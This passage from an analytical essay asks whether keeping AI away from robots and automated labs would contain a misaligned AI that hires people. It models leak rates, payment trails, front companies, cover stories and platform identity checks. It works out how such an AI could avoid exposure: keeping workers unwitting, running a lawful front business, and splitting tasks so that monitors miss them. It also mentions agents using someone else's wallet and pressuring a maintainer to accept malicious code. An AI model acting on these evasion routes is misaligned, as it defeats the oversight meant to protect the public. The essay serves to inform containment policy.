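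If the 1,500 cases happened over two years among an average of 100,000 workers, people let things slip at a rate of roughly 0.75% per worker per year. This is nearly 2,000 times Grimes's rate for leaks that expose a whole secret. Some of the cases were false alarms, and investigators must have missed others, but the estimate suggests that a 1% rate is reasonable for careless talk, even among people who know they shouldn't talk.

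Most of these leaks did little damage because each revealed little. The most serious one in the press shows how much someone could learn by combining them. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story by John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints it. Raper named Los Alamos and its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, and reported that workers handed unfinished parts to one another so that nobody completed a whole piece. He also relayed local guesses that Oppenheimer was making chemical weapons, explosives or a beam that stopped engines.

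The head of security at Los Alamos thought nobody could have prevented the story. He believed Raper had combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. Germany and Japan seem to have done nothing with it. The Soviet Union worked out what the project was for, with the help of spies. The public learned about one of them, Oscar Seborer, only decades later, according to the blog post *history is not known until the bodies are buried* (2020). Wellerstein concludes that luck also helped keep the project secret.

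A misaligned AI could copy the project's compartments but not the conditions that made them work. The project had armed guards, a large staff of investigators and a press that mostly agreed to censor itself. The official history attributes much of the workers' discretion to patriotism and loyalty to the troops, and a freelancer has no such reason to protect a client. The Federation of American Scientists notes that security staff tried to trace every leak, which an AI hiring strangers could hardly do.

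The AI's task would be easier in one respect, because it wouldn't have to hide whole towns as the project did. The conspicuous secrecy around those towns made people curious, but five people doing odd jobs in different cities wouldn't attract a columnist's attention.

### What if nobody talks?

Hiring people leaves records even if every worker keeps quiet:

| Record | Who can usually see it | What it may reveal |
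|---|---|---|
| Accounts and job posts | The hiring website, and partly the public | All the jobs one client has posted |
| Messages | The worker, and often the messaging company | Instructions and cover stories |
| Identity checks | The website or bank that made them | A name, which may belong to someone else |
| Bank transfers | Both banks and both account holders | Who paid whom, how much and when |
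| Cryptocurrency transfers | Anyone, on a public ledger | Amounts and addresses, usually without names |
| Deliveries | The seller, the courier and the recipient | What went where |

Police can often obtain the private records, but usually only once they have a reason to ask. Each company also sees only part of the operation. A bank that processes a $25 payment doesn't know what the errand was, and the courier doesn't know who else has worked for the sender.

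The person or company whose account the AI uses is better placed to notice an operation. They can see every payment from the account and know what the AI was supposed to be doing, so a payment to a stranger in another city should look odd to them. This safeguard works only if somebody checks the account and the money comes from it.

Records help only if someone examines them in time, and the public cases show mixed results. OpenAI took three months to notice that its model had used someone else's wallet, and RentAHuman left up even crude abusive posts. Christina Chapman hosted North Korean programmers' laptops for three years before agents searched her home. But Coinbase caught some of its bribed support workers through monitoring, and AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving its network. OpenAI, Coinbase and AISI all made their discoveries by watching their own systems.

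None of this gives a detection rate, because that would require knowing how many operations went unnoticed. But a calculation shows why the timing of checks matters. Suppose an account holder reviews the payments every 90 days and has a 50% chance of recognising a suspicious one. A two-week operation that starts at a random time has a 16% chance of overlapping with a review, and so about an 8% chance of being exposed before it ends. A six-month operation goes through two reviews and has a 75% chance of being exposed. With weekly reviews, the two-week operation would also have a 75% chance of being exposed.

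Records also change how much one leak reveals. In the leak model, any leak ends the operation, but a worker who knows about only one errand can tell the police about only that errand. If the worker also shows them a payment, the police may be able to identify the account it came from, which may have paid all the other workers. In Russia's sabotage campaign, arrests of recruits have often helped investigators identify people further up the chain.

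Splitting tasks among workers protects an operation less against an investigation than against gossip. The workers may know nothing about one another, but the payments still connect them. Whether investigators can use the payments to identify who is behind the operation depends on how quickly companies respond to requests and whether the name on the account is real.

### When the work is lawful

The leak model fails altogether if the work is lawful and done openly, and only its purpose is hidden. For example, a company with an AI manager might employ 12 people to assemble air-quality sensors. They have contracts, discuss their work over dinner and post photographs of it online. If the AI wants the sensors for something its owners would reject, the workers can't reveal it because they don't know about it.

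Grimes counts only people who know enough about a deception to expose it. No one in this example does, so his formula gives a zero chance of exposure from within, whether the company employs 12 people or 12,000. An AI might not need any human to know what its company is for, whereas a criminal who runs a front business does know and can confess or boast about it.

The argument that large operations are bound to leak has a serious gap, because it doesn't account for operations that hire people to do ordinary jobs. Nothing about the job is wrong, so workers have no moral reason to report it. The payments look normal because they are normal wages, and suppliers see an ordinary customer.

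The purpose could still come out in other ways. If a company hosts the AI and keeps its messages, the plan may appear in them. Staff who work for the business for months may wonder why it makes more sensors than it sells. Accountants, lenders and tax officials look at the business for their own reasons. The business also needs an owner, who may ask questions. Andon Labs' founders, for example, would presumably do so if Luna stopped trying to sell anything.

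The business also has to obtain everything lawfully, because otherwise an honest employee would have something to report. If the harm comes from using the finished product, that use may be the first visibly wrong act, and exposure may then come too late to prevent the harm.

There is no public case of an AI running such a business for a hidden purpose. Luna could hardly keep a staff rota, so a convincing front company is probably beyond current agents unless people do much of the work. But the hard part is running the business, and hiring more people wouldn't make its purpose much harder to hide.

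### Do robots keep secrets better?

Robots don't reveal secrets, so using them would remove the risk that workers leak. In the leak model, if each worker who knows the operation's purpose has a 1% chance of leaking per year, replacing five of them with robots for six months would remove a 2.5% chance of exposure. Replacing 100 for a year would remove a 63% chance. If the workers are doing lawful work and don't know its purpose, replacing them would remove hardly any risk.

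However, robots may keep more detailed records than people do. A laboratory robot can log the time and volume of every transfer, whereas a technician might write a few lines in a notebook. Software can also check a robot's instructions before the robot carries them out, as in the self-driving laboratory, but an employer can't check a technician's actions in the same way.

Robot logs, like wages, can look innocent, because they show what a machine did but not necessarily why. They are an obstacle to a misaligned AI if the laboratory's owner holds and reads them, but not if only the AI reads them. A human worker's memory is vaguer than a log, but the AI doesn't control it.

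Today's robots also need people around them, as the machines in Ginkgo's laboratory did. An AI using a laboratory like that could be exposed by the detailed machine logs or by the many people working there.

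## Does restricting robots and automated labs still contain a misaligned AI?

Keeping an AI away from robots and automated laboratories protects people only from plans that hired workers would carry out less well. The containment value of the restriction is therefore a subtraction:

containment value = S(robots and people) − S(people only)

S is the chance that the harmful plan succeeds. The first term is the chance if the AI can use both robots and people, and the second is the chance if it can use only people.

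If people can fully replace the machines, the two chances are equal and the restriction doesn't reduce the risk. If people can't replace them at all, S(people only) is zero and the restriction removes the whole risk. The restriction shouldn't increase the risk, because an AI that has robots can leave them idle.

Restricting robots also has no value if no robot can do the work, since the AI would use people anyway. Barring AI from using humanoids to collect parcels would prevent almost nothing in 2026, because hardly any humanoid could collect one. The same rule could be much more useful in ten years.

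An AI may also have several plans to choose from. Suppose one plan would succeed 60% of the time with robots and 5% with people, while another would succeed 40% of the time either way. Without robots, the AI would switch to the second plan, so a restriction would lower its best chance of success from 60% to 40%. If the first plan were its only option, the restriction would lower that chance by 55 percentage points.

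### How clever is the AI?

On their website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to think that restricting robots and automated labs would do almost nothing to contain an AI far more intelligent than people, because it might need only a couple of assistants in a biology laboratory. They also doubt that a restriction would hold. Such an AI could take over robots by hacking them or tricking their owners, and companies might voluntarily put AI in charge of whole fleets. They think anyone who feels safe because an AI is "in a box" has failed to imagine its options.

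Their claim about the two assistants depends on the AI designing something that two people could make with ordinary laboratory work. Nobody can test whether such a design exists, so the claim is hard to refute, but it also gives no reason to think weaker systems could do the same. They also believe that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. If so, a clever AI could get much more out of existing robots than people do, and restricting its access to them would matter more.

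The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares the worry about very intelligent systems but is more hopeful about earlier ones. He calls this kind of safeguard option control, because it limits what an AI can do without changing its goals. Its central difficulty is that an advanced AI might use strategies that people couldn't have thought of or wouldn't recognise as they happened. Carlsmith therefore thinks option control is most promising for AI systems that are not yet superintelligent, which could then help researchers make later systems safe.

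He also argues that a restriction can be useful even if it leaves some routes open. In his framework, an AI goes rogue if its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 40. It will attempt any plan that has more than a 40% chance of working. If a restriction lowers the chance from 50% to 35%, the AI doesn't try, and the risk falls from 50% to zero. But if it values cooperation at only 10, it still tries, and the risk falls only to 35%.

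This bonus depends on the AI estimating its chances well and acting on the estimate. Current agents may not do that. The agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code seems to have mistaken a real project for part of its exercise.

### How much physical work does the harm take?

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

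- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people

An AI that lacked any of the four requirements would fail. Hired people could help with the second. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's view that an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to carry out the physical steps of a biological attack. But people can't help with the fourth, since an AI would still have to reach the last isolated communities after society had collapsed. On RAND's analysis, a restriction that successfully kept capable robots from AI would make extinction by these routes very unlikely, however many people the AI could hire at the start.

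The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these risks, thinks RAND chose the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI needs only to take control, after which it could do whatever it liked at its own pace. The reply gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. It adds that an AI might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for any work it needed.

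The Observatory is right that an AI could cause a catastrophe without killing everyone. But Rotterdam is a poor example of how easily it could do so, because a German army had already invaded the Netherlands and was there to enforce the surrender. A few hired strangers could spread fear, but to occupy a country without robots, an AI would need a great many people willing to act as its soldiers.

### Will there be any restriction left?

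In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which it is too late to ask these questions. In the scenario he considers most likely to end in catastrophe, companies have deployed AI very widely before anything goes wrong. AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, design and operate robots, make most trades and would fight any war. Few people understand the most important parts of the economy, and AI systems do most of the checking of other AI systems. The danger is that many of these systems turn against people at once.

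An AI in that position doesn't need to hire a stranger to move a box. When Christiano gave the talk, he thought people would probably have been fine if every existing deep-learning system had turned on them. He therefore attributes much of the danger to how society will have deployed AI by the time systems might do so.

His scenario is therefore a reason to impose restrictions early. He expects AI systems to reach this position "unless we deliberately change the way we deploy AI", and keeping them out of factories and weapons would be one such change. Even in his optimistic scenarios, AI systems acting together could eventually take over, but people don't let them reach that position until there are good grounds to believe they wouldn't try.

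### Five people and one job

Combining the chances from the earlier examples gives a rough idea of S(people only) for a small plan. Suppose an AI gives five people the same 20-step job and needs only one of them to succeed. Three things have to go right:

1. It recruits all five without anyone reporting it. If 10% of people comply and 2% report, the chance is 36%.
2. None of the five gives it away during the next six months. At a leak rate of 1% a year, the chance is 97.5%.
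3. At least one worker gets every step right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance is 89%.

Multiplying these gives about 32%. (The rounded figures give 31%.)

If a cover story gets half the people to accept and only one in a thousand to report it, the first chance rises to 99%, as before, and the plan's chance of success rises to 86%.

All these inputs are assumptions, so neither result is a forecast. The example only shows which of the three obstacles matters most:

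| Change to the first version | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No change | 32% |
| Nobody reports the AI during recruitment | 87% |
| Nobody leaks afterwards | 32% |
| At least one worker is certain to succeed | 36% |

The biggest obstacle to this small plan, by far, is that people may report it while they are being recruited. Leaks hardly matter, because only five people could talk and the plan lasts only six months.

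If a robot could do the same job 98% of the time and leave no trace, barring the AI from using it would be worth 66 points if the hired workers know what they are helping the AI do, but only 12 if they don't. A cover story that keeps them from knowing would therefore remove most of the restriction's value.

A robot that keeps records might be less attractive to the AI than a deceived person. If the owner had a 50% chance of discovering the plan in time from the robot's logs, the robot's chance of success would be 49%. An AI that had to choose between the robot and the unwitting workers would choose the workers, so restricting robots would do nothing to contain it.

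Deception also makes failure more likely, since unwitting workers are less able to notice mistakes. If it lowered their success rate from 95% to 90% a step, the chance that at least one of the five finished would fall to 48%, and the plan's overall chance of success would fall from 86% to 46%. The AI's own mistakes could also ruin the plan. If there were a 30% chance that the instructions given to all five workers contained a fatal flaw, the overall chance would fall from 86% to 60%. Once an AI can recruit freely, it is limited mainly by the quality of its plan and of the work.

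### Plans that need thousands of people

A plan that needs 2,000 people for three years, however, has no realistic chance of staying secret if 10% of the people approached comply and 2% report it. The AI would have to approach about 20,000 people and could expect about 400 reports.

The cover story that made the small plan workable isn't enough for this one, which needs 2,000 workers. If half the people approached accept and one in a thousand reports the approach, hiring that many takes about 4,000 approaches, and the chance that nobody reports is 2%. To raise that chance to 50%, the reporting rate would have to be no more than about one in 5,800. If the workers also knew a guilty secret and each had a 1% chance per year of leaking it, exposure would be practically certain over 6,000 person-years of work.

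A restriction on robots could therefore be worth nearly all of S(robots and people) for plans of this size. One such plan is a RAND scenario in which an AI covertly manufactures greenhouse gases on an enormous scale. Vermeer lists hiding the operation from international monitors as one of the conditions for success.

The exception, again, is a large business that operates lawfully and openly, where the number of employees hardly matters. Such a business could also build robots if nobody found that suspicious.

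People are also poor substitutes for robots in a sudden, large-scale attack. In a later RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) point out that a single security flaw could give a hostile state or a rogue AI control of many robots at once, and they warn that millions of robots might be one software update away from this. An AI can't recruit people with an update. To get a thousand recruits, it would have to approach about 2,000 people even if half of them agreed. If each approach had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reported, the AI would have only a 14% chance of avoiding any report.

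### What could governments restrict?

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The policies they list as examples include:

- keeping AGI out of the software that controls robots, and using narrower AI designed for navigation and the task
- allowing software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station
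- limiting a robot's speed, strength and range of movement to what its job requires
- banning fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk

The last of these may be the most useful against an AI that can also hire people, because it would keep a human involved in the final assembly, where a plan split into separate tasks is easiest to recognise.

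The third follows the computer security principle that a device should have only the functions it needs. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. But mobility and dexterity also make robots worth buying. They conclude that there are few ways, if any, to restrict these capabilities everywhere without economic costs, and they doubt that broad bans would be desirable or feasible outside the most sensitive settings.

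Restrictions on robots are also hard to enforce. A manufacturer might design a robot that meets the wording of a ban but defeats its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check the enormous number of robots that companies are likely to sell. Automated laboratories should be easier to inspect because there are far fewer of them, and each has staff and an address. A rule for laboratories could therefore be quite strict without affecting most users of robots.

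### Could hired people unlock the robots?

Even if a restriction blocks an AI's access to robots or automated labs, a person may still be able to give it access. The charging-station rule, for example, would prevent remote hijacking but depends on nobody at the station working for the AI. Hired people might also build new robots or start a company that buys them.

S(people only) has to include the chance that the AI gets robots through these routes. Suppose a plan would succeed 60% of the time with robots and 10% with people, so the restriction appears to lower the AI's chance of success by 50 percentage points. If the AI has a 30% chance of getting somebody to give it robots and loses nothing by trying, its overall chance is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%, or 25%, and the restriction lowers it by only 35 points. If a failed attempt would expose the AI and end the plan, its overall chance is 18%,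 which is still higher than the 10% it would have without trying to get robots.

In such cases the restriction may only delay the plan. A ban on AI control of factories would not prevent the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar expect, in which AI directs human workers. It could prolong that stage, though, because an AI that had to hide a factory's purpose might take longer to build it.

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. If people have a 5% chance each month of discovering the plan and stopping it, a one-year delay gives them a 46% chance. If the plan would otherwise have had a 60% chance of success, the delay cuts that to 32%. But an AI that does nothing conspicuous while it waits may face a much lower risk of discovery. In that case, the delay helps only if people use the year for something else, such as developing better methods of testing AI.

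Delaying the factories could also slow AI development. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to supply AI developers with much more energy and computing power. Holding back the robots would delay that supply, unless other countries built the factories instead.

### Would the AI need people alive?

A second argument for restricting robots is that it keeps AI dependent on people, which gives even a misaligned AI a reason to keep them alive and cooperative. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who researches the future course of AI, describes the point at which this dependence would end. She calls AI self-sufficient if it has the mines, chip factories and robots to keep growing its own population without human labour. Such AI could maintain itself and repair what broke even if a plague killed every human.

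AI is still far from being able to survive without people. Power stations and data centres would soon fail, so an AI that caused human extinction would probably bring about its own end. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI suggests banning humanoid robots to "make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". The reader also thinks a ban would protect jobs, but concedes that rogue nations might develop the robots anyway.

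An AI that depends on human workers has a good reason not to kill everyone. This dependence gives much less protection against smaller disasters, because the AI could do terrible damage to one city and still have plenty of people to run its data centres. It also wouldn't have to treat its workers well, since human rulers who needed labour often got it by force.

An AI that depends on people also has a motive to end that dependence. A misaligned AI that understood this might cooperate for years while helping people build robots that would replace human workers. Nobody would find its help suspicious, because the robots would be profitable.

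People can use a misaligned AI's dependence on their labour as leverage only if they know the AI is misaligned. A data-centre technician could refuse to replace a failed server, but won't if the AI seems to be working normally. Workers would also need to act together, because one technician who walks out is easy to replace.

People could lose this power without an AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken the ways people control society, including voting and consumer choice. Alt and colleagues describe how this could happen physically. Once machines do most of the work in a warehouse or port, companies redesign it around them, and people lose the practical knowledge to run it themselves. They compare the problem to cities built around cars, which planners have spent decades trying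 to change.

Restricting robots helps people keep the skills to run ports and power stations, so a society could switch off a suspicious AI with less disruption. The containment formula doesn't include this benefit. However, restricting robots wouldn't stop AI from replacing office workers, who also have some control over what their organisations do.

### Trade with an AI

A more optimistic version of the dependence argument treats an AI's dependence on people as a basis for trade. *Beyond Control*, an essay on the strategic case for AI rights, describes a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to let AI systems make contracts and hold property. They argue that an AI would have little reason to trust a bare promise of good treatment, because people could break the promise whenever it suited them. But if both sides gained from repeated trade, each would lose by attacking the other.

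Barnett (2024) similarly argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that legal freedoms would give AI systems less reason to deceive people, since they could pursue their aims openly. Restricting robots might support this sort of bargain, because people could still sell physical work that AI systems couldn't easily do themselves.

But the proposal conflicts with another safeguard. An AI with property and the right to make contracts could hire people without a sponsor, and getting money without a sponsor is one of the main things today's agents can't do. If the AI were misaligned, its freedom to trade would raise S(people only) and so reduce the restriction's value. Carlsmith warns of the same conflict when he discusses rewarding AI systems for cooperating. He thinks such rewards are more promising for weaker systems, since a dominant AI could take what people offered it.

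### More chances to notice

If an AI has to use people, it usually has to send messages and make payments that operating a robot wouldn't require, and each one gives somebody a chance to notice the plan. Carlsmith explains that a plan with more harmful actions is harder to hide, even when overseers can't check every action. If they check a random 10% of an AI's actions and recognise anything harmful they see, a plan that takes one harmful action has a 90% chance of escaping notice. With ten such actions the chance is 35%, and with 100 it is practically zero.

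So if an AI must replace one command to a robot with ten messages to hired people, the chance of catching it rises from 10% to 65%. This higher chance of catching the AI could be the best reason to restrict robots, even if people can do all the work.

The calculation assumes that overseers would recognise each message as harmful, but splitting up a task is meant to prevent that. If overseers recognised only one harmful message in ten, the chance of catching the AI would fall from 65% to about 10%, roughly the same as for a single robot command that they could recognise.

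Overseers also have to respond in time. Carlsmith notes that an AI could concentrate its harmful actions in a short period, so checks find them too late. Hired people usually take longer to start than robots or automated labs, which gives overseers more time to respond.

However, robots can also give overseers chances to catch a misaligned AI. A well-run automated laboratory has software checks, which an AI would avoid by moving its work to hired technicians. Forcing an AI to use people therefore makes it easier to catch if it would otherwise have used poorly supervised robots, but could make it harder to catch if it would have used a laboratory that logs everything, unless somebody also watches whom it hires.

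### What if sellers and platforms check their customers?

Some restrictions on robots won't work without checks on customers. A cloud laboratory that runs experiments for remote clients can't keep out a misaligned AI without knowing who placed each order. Suppliers and hiring platforms could run similar checks, which would also make it harder for an AI to use people.

The combination can be worth far more than either safeguard alone. Take the earlier example, in which a robot succeeds 98% of the time and unwitting workers give the AI an 86% chance. Suppose it has to hire each of the five workers through a different platform, and each platform has an independent 20% chance of detecting a false customer and stopping the plan. The AI's chance of passing all five checks is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which lowers its chance of success with people to 28%. If it can choose either route, the results are:

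| Safeguard | AI's best route | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Robots | 98% |
| Robots restricted | People | 86% |
| Platforms check customers | Robots | 98% |
| Both | People | 28% |

The restriction alone is worth 12 points and the checks alone are worth nothing, but together they are worth 70, so assessing either one separately would miss most of its value.

The five checks may not be independent, though. If all the platforms rely on the same identity document, a good false document would get the AI past all of them. The AI would then have an 80% chance of passing and, with both safeguards in place, a 69% chance of success. Platforms would therefore gain more from checking different things than from repeating one check. They could also share warnings about customers they had rejected, so that an AI couldn't try again on the next platform.

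Identity checks have a mixed record. The North Korean programmers got past many employers' checks with stolen identities and a helper at an American address, so a person can help software pass a check it couldn't pass alone.

Identity checks are weakest against an AI that works for a real company. Luna, for example, advertised for staff using its owner's genuine documents, so any platform that checked them would have found nothing wrong. For customers like this, a seller has to find out whether a responsible person at the company knows about the order, as well as whether the company exists.

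Such checks cost money and inconvenience honest customers, so they would make little sense for a $25 errand. They also don't cover people hired through private messages, as many of Russia's saboteurs were. They are more practical for things that few customers need and an AI couldn't easily get elsewhere, such as time in a specialised laboratory or access to a secure site. The seller could phone the company before accepting an order, but the call has to reach a human, and Luna answers its shop's phone itself.
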